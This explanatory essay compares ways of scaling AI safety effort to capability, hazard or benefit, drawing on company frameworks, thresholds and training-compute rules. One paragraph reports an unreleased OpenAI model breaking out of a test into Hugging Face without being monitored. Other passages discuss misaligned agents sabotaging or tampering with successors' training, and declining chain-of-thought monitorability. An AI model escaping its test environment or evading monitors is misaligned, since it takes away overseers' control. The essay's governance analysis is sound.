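# Should Safety Effort Track an AI System's Benefit, Its Capability or Its Hazard?

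## What safety effort can be matched to

In AI rules, proportionality is the principle that the precautions around a system should fit the system. Software that helps run a power grid, for example, needs many more precautions than a spam filter. Few people who write AI laws or company policies dispute this. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification of AI systems, says that jurisdictions around the world have converged on obligations proportionate to potential harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes the same view. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers sort risks by severity and scale so that resources go where likelihood and impact are greatest.

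Some rules match safety effort to what a model can do, and others to the harm it could cause where people use it. Some writers would also weigh the good it does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which compares AI laws, uses a coding scheme that separates provisions that target a system's abilities regardless of use from provisions that target a use regardless of ability. The scheme has another label for provisions that target a harmful outcome.

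The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) stated the principle early but didn't define the measure precisely. A 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced these 23 guidelines, and the Future of Life Institute published them. Under principle 21, risks from AI systems call for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". That could mean the impact of a model if the worst actors use it or the impact of a product as sold, before or after safeguards. Principle 20 instead ties "commensurate care and resources" to the importance of advanced AI in the history of life, which presumably includes benefits as well as harms.

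The choice of yardstick for safety effort was one reason Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to put safeguards against catastrophic harm in place. He described the key question as whether regulation should start from the cost and quantity of computation behind a model or from "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, an objection that size is a poor guide to ability. He also objected that the bill imposed stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. A perfect test of ability would resolve only the first objection.

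### From computation to risk

Safety effort is everything that people spend or give up to reduce harm: testing, safeguards, security, monitoring, delay and lost usefulness. Lost usefulness is easy to forget because it isn't recorded as an expense, but a chatbot that refuses every question about viruses is less useful to biology students. A rule's scaling basis is the quantity to which it matches safety effort. The main candidates are capability, hazard and benefit. Capability and hazard are links in a chain that begins with training a model.

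Developers train a model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and they count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More training computation ("compute") has generally produced more capability. Capability is the most a model can do with good instructions, suitable tools and enough running time, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a tester who gives a model no tools will find less capability than an attacker who supplies them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold, but it adds that the boundary of the frontier moves with a system's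 tools, permissions and operating environment, so even this definition depends partly on the system's setting.

Hazard is the harm a system could cause in its setting, given its abilities, tendencies, access and users, before counting safeguards. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, the word more loosely means any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Two products built on the same model can differ greatly in hazard if only one of them can move money. Exposure is how many people or assets a hazard can reach, and how often. *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, borrows a scheme from climate science that also includes vulnerability, meaning how badly a given harm would hurt the people it reaches. Vulnerable users are part of a system's setting, so a product for small children is more hazardous than the same product for adults.

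Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Novelli and colleagues express risk as hazard divided by safeguards. This is more useful as an illustration than as a formula, because taken literally it would mean that a system with no safeguards carries infinite risk.

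Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer arithmetic that one can actually run, at least for misuse. For each route to harm they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An AI system's marginal risk is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm without it. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so expected harm is $20 million a year. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, which raises expected harm to $45 million a year. The model's marginal risk is $25 million a year.

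Anterola and colleagues then multiply this difference by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when the public can reach the model through the developer's servers. It is lower when only approved customers can, and it may exceed 1 when anyone can download the model, since people can then copy it, retrain it and remove its protections. With a factor of 0.2 for approved customers, the $25 million becomes $5 million, although the model's capability is the same. The real inputs are much less certain than this example makes them look. For cyberattacks the paper relies largely on its authors' own assumptions, and for biological weapons they judged the evidence too thin to support a number.

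*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and capability a better one. But capability leaves out how many malicious people want to use a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Risk estimates include these factors but, according to the paper, are highly unreliable for now. Risk is therefore the closest to what people care about but the hardest to measure, and most of the argument over what safety effort should track comes back to this trade-off.

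Benefit, the value of a deployment to its users and to society, is outside the chain. It differs from the developer's revenue because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a fundamental scientific advance may never show up in a company's accounts. Benefit gets less attention than the other terms. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues has more than a hundred entries but none for benefit. Benefit and hazard also don't vary independently, because both often come from the same ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of skill in biological research, which speeds drug discovery but could also make it easier to make a biological weapon.

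### Coverage, care and deployment

People who disagree about whether safety effort should track benefit, capability or hazard are often answering different questions. They may be asking which systems a rule applies to, how much safety effort a covered system needs, or whether anyone should use the system given the risk that remains. A single rule can use a different basis for each question.

To decide which systems a rule covers, a regulator needs a measure it can check early and cheaply. Mistakes at this stage are fairly easy to repair, because a system that turns out to be harmless can then face light duties. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies, as an initial filter but never to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead. To decide how much care a system needs, they rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are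 defined abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Risk thresholds, stated levels of risk above which a system is unacceptable, fit most naturally with decisions about deployment. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in theory. But because risk estimates for AI are so poor, they would use these thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them alone, mainly by helping companies choose capability thresholds.

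Company frameworks follow a similar order. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, a dangerous capability triggers closer assessment and possibly stronger safeguards. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or train it further.

Separating these questions narrows some disputes. Newsom's objection to stringent standards for basic functions concerns how much care a law requires. It counts against a law that imposes the full set of duties on every model it covers. It does not by itself count against using compute to decide coverage, because a law could cover every large model and still require little of those that do trivial work.

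It is generally agreed that care should be proportionate, but how much care that requires is also less settled. In EU law a proportionate measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary (no equally effective measure is less restrictive) and balanced, so that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The European Commission's AI Office held a series of workshops on how to apply this test to the evaluations that developers of the most advanced models must carry out. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) reports that no clear, scientifically grounded method exists for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Without such a method for evaluations, regulators are some way from being able to say how much safety effort is enough.

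### Two readings of "track benefit"

The "benefit" in that legal test is the benefit of the safety measure, such as the information gained from evaluating a model. Matching safety effort to the benefit of the AI system itself is a different proposal, and it has two readings with opposite implications.

On the allowance reading, a more valuable system is allowed to pose more risk, just as society tolerates side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a cough sweet. Koessler and colleagues accept a version of this view, in which greater benefits can justify a less strict risk threshold. For them, benefits count when someone sets the threshold, even if they no longer count when someone applies it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that a developer must show the claimed benefit for the proposed use, rather than rely on the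 general promise of AI, and must compare it with existing practice and less intrusive alternatives.

On the contribution reading, those who gain more from a system should spend more on making it safe. This differs from an allowance, which relaxes the limit that safety effort has to meet. The nearest support in the EU discussion comes from Mougan and colleagues, who would weigh the burden of an evaluation relative to the size and capacity of the company that bears it. Their proposal tracks capacity rather than gain, and a rich company may gain little from a particular system.

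### Three deployments of one model

Suppose a company trains a single, highly capable general-purpose model that other firms can build into their products, and three deployments follow.

- A toy maker puts the model into a talking bear. It is a novelty: children chat with it, and it can do nothing except talk.
- A hospital uses the model for triage. It reads the notes on arriving patients and ranks them by urgency, and nurses act on the ranking.
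- The company itself runs the model as a research agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent writes and runs code and holds passwords to many of the company's computers. This is an internal deployment, with no public release.

The scaling bases distribute effort among them as follows.

| Scaling basis | Toy chatbot | Triage tool | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
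| Capability | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |
| Hazard | Least | High | Most, while its access stays wide |
| Benefit, as an allowance | Strictest limit on risk | Most latitude | In between |
| Benefit, as a contribution | Least | Most, if patients' gains count | Most, if only the developer's gains count |

The order in the hazard row depends on details. An agent with wide access could quickly damage or leak whatever its passwords unlock, so it probably belongs at the top. If it were confined to one sealed computer, the triage tool would take its place, since ranking a patient wrongly can kill them. The bear comes last only on severity. If the toy maker sells a million of them, its exposure is far larger than the hospital's, and its users are children.

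On the allowance reading, the bear faces the strictest limit because it provides so little benefit. But a strict limit doesn't necessarily require a large safety budget. The toy maker's cheapest way to meet it may be to replace the powerful model with a small one that offers some songs and stories.

Newsom objected to the tie in the capability row, but someone who favors matching safety effort to capability would say the tie is correct. The bear and the agent run on the same model, and a thief who copied it from the company's servers would get all of its abilities, whichever product it had been running.

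## The case for capability: company safety frameworks

The main argument for treating the bear and the agent alike is that a general-purpose model doesn't stay in one product, and its developer can't list its uses in advance. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By the time Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, the models could browse the web, run code, use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. A company that had matched its precautions to the products of 2023 would have fallen behind with each new ability.

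A model can also end up outside the setting its developer planned. Thieves can copy its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and users can find wordings that get past its restrictions (jailbreaking). In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A safety team that looked only at the setting might have rated this model a minor hazard, since it had no customers and no permission to access anything outside the test.

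Testers can also find out what a model is able to do before anyone does harm with it, which matters because for some harms the first incident would already be a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for the closest tracking of capabilities that the company can measure and that could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair.

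This argument is about catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm from a talking toy bear that gives a child dangerous advice falls far below that threshold, and knowing how good the bear's model is at virology would not help prevent it.

### If-then commitments

Companies turn this argument into if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model has a certain ability. OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons is one example.

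1. The developer builds a threat model, an account of how a severe harm could come about. Here, people with basic technical training use an AI model to make a weapon of a known type.
2. It sets a threshold, the ability that would make this scenario meaningfully more likely. OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to such novices, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021.
3. It tests whether a model has reached the threshold. The tests should bring out everything the model can do, so companies often run them on a version without safeguards.
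4. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI requires tighter security, and protections against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access.
5. Someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. At OpenAI an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

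This procedure accounts for hazard in the threat model. A company considers attackers when it sets a threshold, but not again for each product, so the complaint by Koessler and colleagues that capability leaves out malicious users is only half true of these frameworks. Considering attackers only at that stage saves a great deal of work, but a threshold can go out of date if the number of would-be attackers grows.

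Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. It also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have the required safeguards ready in time.

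To meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Williams and Freund count twelve companies that now have one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that presents their own view. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, puts capability thresholds first among the features these policies share.

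### The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
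| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon | A similar argument that also covers well-funded teams |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
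| Automated research and development | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish the findings with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

A model crosses the non-novel weapons threshold if it significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. To cross the novel weapons threshold, it must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

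Anthropic's threshold for automated research currently covers only research on AI itself. A model could cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means that two normal years of progress happen in one. If computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, so the gain at twice the rate would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. This second test measures the pace of the whole field rather than the ability of any particular model.

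Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. The research agent could meet this description, but the toy bear could not. The threshold might stop applying to the agent if the company took away the agent's passwords and stopped relying on its work, even though its abilities would be unchanged. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

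The table's threshold column is accordingly headed "Capability or usage threshold". The policy's safeguard requirements already depended on setting. From 2024, Anthropic required intensive attack testing for models open to the general public, but accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers. Anthropic, the company most associated with scaling by capability, therefore uses hazard as well, most clearly where the concern is what an AI system might do on its own initiative.

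### From fixed levels to a strong argument

Anthropic's 2023 policy set specific requirements, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold. Anthropic removed both numbers in 2024, saying that research quickly made such details obsolete and that the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. The revised policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than a pass on tests fixed in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below, since capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

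Version 3.0, in February 2026, extended this approach to safeguards. Anthropic had found it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models would need, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. At the misalignment threshold, for example, a developer could at first argue that its models aren't capable of serious sabotage. Once that stopped being convincing, it would need other grounds, such as restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Anthropic now uses ASLs only for protections already in place.

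Williams and Freund mention another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

The new approach is more flexible but harder to check. An outsider can verify that a company has installed a classifier, but needs expertise and access to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It would like third parties to judge the arguments, but for now it mostly judges its own. Its policy requires an outside review of its regular Risk Reports only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust,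 a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

### Four frameworks compared

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026, and its overview page, *Frontier Safety*, lists no later version. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the Frontier AI Framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but in August the company said that it was rewriting the framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

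| Company | Trigger | Required safeguard | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3.4) | Four capability or usage thresholds | At least ASL-3 protections for weapons; mainly reporting for misalignment; security, monitoring and alignment work for automated research | No unconditional rule; delay in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI (2) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At High, tighter security, plus protections against misuse or misalignment in some areas | No deployment at High until safeguards suffice; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
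| Google DeepMind (3.1) | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels below them | Assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk; a raised security standard for misuse | No broad deployment until an internal body approves a safety case |
| Meta (2) | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity or loss of control | Measures that depend on the model's risk rating before safeguards, then a check of residual risk | Deploy or develop such a model only when safeguards are defined, in place and validated |

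The Google DeepMind stopping rule comes from a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The companies disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to track. OpenAI and Meta list cybersecurity among their triggers, but Anthropic's table has no row for it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological risks without explanation. They suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have to halt development of a model whose only exceptional skill was hacking, even if the model crossed none of Anthropic's four thresholds.

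If safeguards depend only on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a model just below it needs much less protection than one just above, although the two are almost equally dangerous. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reduces this difference with Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger a proportionate response when risks become significant but before a model reaches a critical level. This fits the framework's stated aim of addressing risks "in proportion to their severity" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

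Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes, then works out scenarios that could produce them and assesses how much a model would contribute. It rates the model before counting safeguards, but with the tools that would be available in the proposed deployment, so the rating depends partly on the planned deployment. If Meta later lets people download a model it had kept on its own servers, it updates its published risk assessment.

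OpenAI has moved in the other direction, from limiting residual risk to labeling models by capability. Under the December 2023 framework, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards and would further develop only those that scored "high" or below. Under version 2, OpenAI bases the label on the model's capability and separately assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, so adding safeguards cannot lower the label. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had still not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, the highest level on the scale.

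### How the thresholds worked in practice

OpenAI needed that response sixteen months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. The pause was narrower than a halt to development, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

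OpenAI then imposed further restrictions. Its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as evidence of growing risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest frontier run on hold. The company also required a new form of monitoring, which takes roughly 20% extra compute, for its most capable training runs. On 1 September it decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the first model the company has designated Critical and says its release requires stronger safeguards.

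The episode is good evidence that a capability threshold can make a company do more safety work before a model reaches the public. But the threshold did not account for how hard the model is to supervise. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model's documentation describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor its chain of thought, the working text it produces before acting. OpenAI's new monitors relied on that text. Two models with equal hacking skill can need very different amounts of safety effort if one is much harder to supervise.

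Anthropic had planned to apply safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and expected the evidence to be clear enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic reports that, in practice, models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its own uncertainty about the risk made it hard to persuade others to act.

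Anthropic has also had trouble defining its automated research threshold, which it acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize". An earlier version of the policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced it with one based on compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The tests may improve, but a company that keeps changing a threshold as its models approach it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the threshold constrains what it does.

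### Why Anthropic loosened its commitments

Version 3.0 also removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer, which makes pausing a collective action problem. If careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also says that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

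Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment to strong future safeguards was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic had also committed to protecting more capable models against theft by states, but now recommends this to the industry instead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

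Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent a credible warning, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. The new policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

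Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could make firmer promises, such as guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

The ambiguity of the thresholds is a real problem for scaling safety effort with capability. The loosening is weaker evidence against that approach, because a company that matched safety effort to hazard would have the same competitors and temptation to relax. The loosening is mainly evidence against relying on voluntary commitments once safeguards become expensive.

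### The November 2026 delay

Anthropic did slow down later that year. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so prevention could keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks.

News reports described the measure differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quoted Amodei as saying that pretraining, the first main stage of training, would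 move from November to January, which matches Ortutay's description. Existing models stayed available, and more than 100 technical employees moved from developing more advanced models to safety work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay could be extended if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

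Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was a higher standard of safety. The decision looks more like a judgment call than the result of an if-then commitment. Anthropic's policy allows for that, since an April 2026 revision made explicit that the company might pause even where its formal commitments did not require it. The delay also shows that a leading developer can manage some restraint on its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares even rose on the news. But a six-week delay only slightly tests the worry that a developer that pauses will fall behind.

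Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

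In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" (quoted in Ortutay) unless safety and security improve to match. This would keep the if-then form but take the decision away from companies that lose ground by stopping. Williams and Freund thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push for regulation, and Amodei's proposal is close to that.

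If a law could block training, a regulator would have to decide before the model existed and could be tested. Anthropic was in the same position when it postponed its model. The regulator would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities, or on something it can count beforehand, such as the computation the developer plans to use.

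## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before a large training run begins, because they have to decide how many chips to use and for how long. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have therefore used compute thresholds to select models for extra scrutiny. But compute doesn't measure capability directly, and the relation between the two has changed a good deal since legislators chose their thresholds.

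### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text that developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most designs a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to learn from one token. To predict the token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

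Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold that the US government chose in 2023. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only the parameters in use.

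Someone who doesn't know a model's size can instead estimate its training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, 10,000 of them would need about 13 weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations.

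It is less obvious which operations to include. After the main training run (pretraining), developers train the model further to follow instructions and perform particular tasks. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, this later work would count too. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it usually added only about 1% to the total and because other companies often repeat it on a model they have obtained. But they acknowledge that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

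### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers increase compute. Smaller errors tend to go with greater ability. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. Each step holds only on average, which is why they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

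Supporters of training compute as a proxy for capability prefer it to better proxies for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the calculation costs almost nothing. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the model's design. Evasion is also discouraged, because a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. A capability test is easier to game, since a developer can get a low score by testing the model badly.

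Compute also costs money, so a threshold exempts most small developers. The 10²⁵ run described above would take about 22 million chip-hours. If an hour on an older chip like the A100 costs $1, the final run would cost about $22 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Few university laboratories could pay that, but a well-funded startup could.

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They would allow some precautionary safeguards on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also think most rules for AI shouldn't depend on compute at all.

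The first US rule of this kind was close to what they recommend. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs, planned or under way, that used more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order did not cap training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A model trained with that little compute would be a weak chatbot but might still help someone design a pathogen, so even this early compute rule adjusted for hazard.

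President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. It had been in force for less than fifteen months, and in mid-2024 no model in public use had reached 10²⁶, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could tell whether a threshold was in the right place. Known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, occurred in models far below either threshold.

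Hooker also pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the case against compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, the two runs took roughly 7 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still performed better with less compute, so data and methods clearly matter a great deal.

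Hooker also complained that the laws didn't specify how to count training compute. A vague measure lets companies choose the definition that suits them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Hooker instead proposed both a threshold that moves automatically with the distribution of models released each year and an index that combines compute with several measures of performance.

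Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Hooker's examples seriously undermine a rule that treats compute as a measure of risk. If a rule uses compute only to decide which models to examine more closely, a false alarm does little harm, but a miss is more serious because nobody is obliged to examine a model below the threshold. Such a rule therefore depends on dangerous models rarely needing less compute than the threshold.

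### Capable models with less compute

That condition has become harder to meet, for several reasons:

- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Better methods and cleaner data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler expected this to erode the value of any fixed line, though gradually.
- **Distillation.** Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. Much of the small model's ability then comes from compute that someone spent on the large one, and a simple count for the small model leaves that out.
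- **Inference-time computation.** A model often does better if it works on a problem for longer before answering. This happens after training, so it adds nothing to the training count.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers now do this on a large scale.

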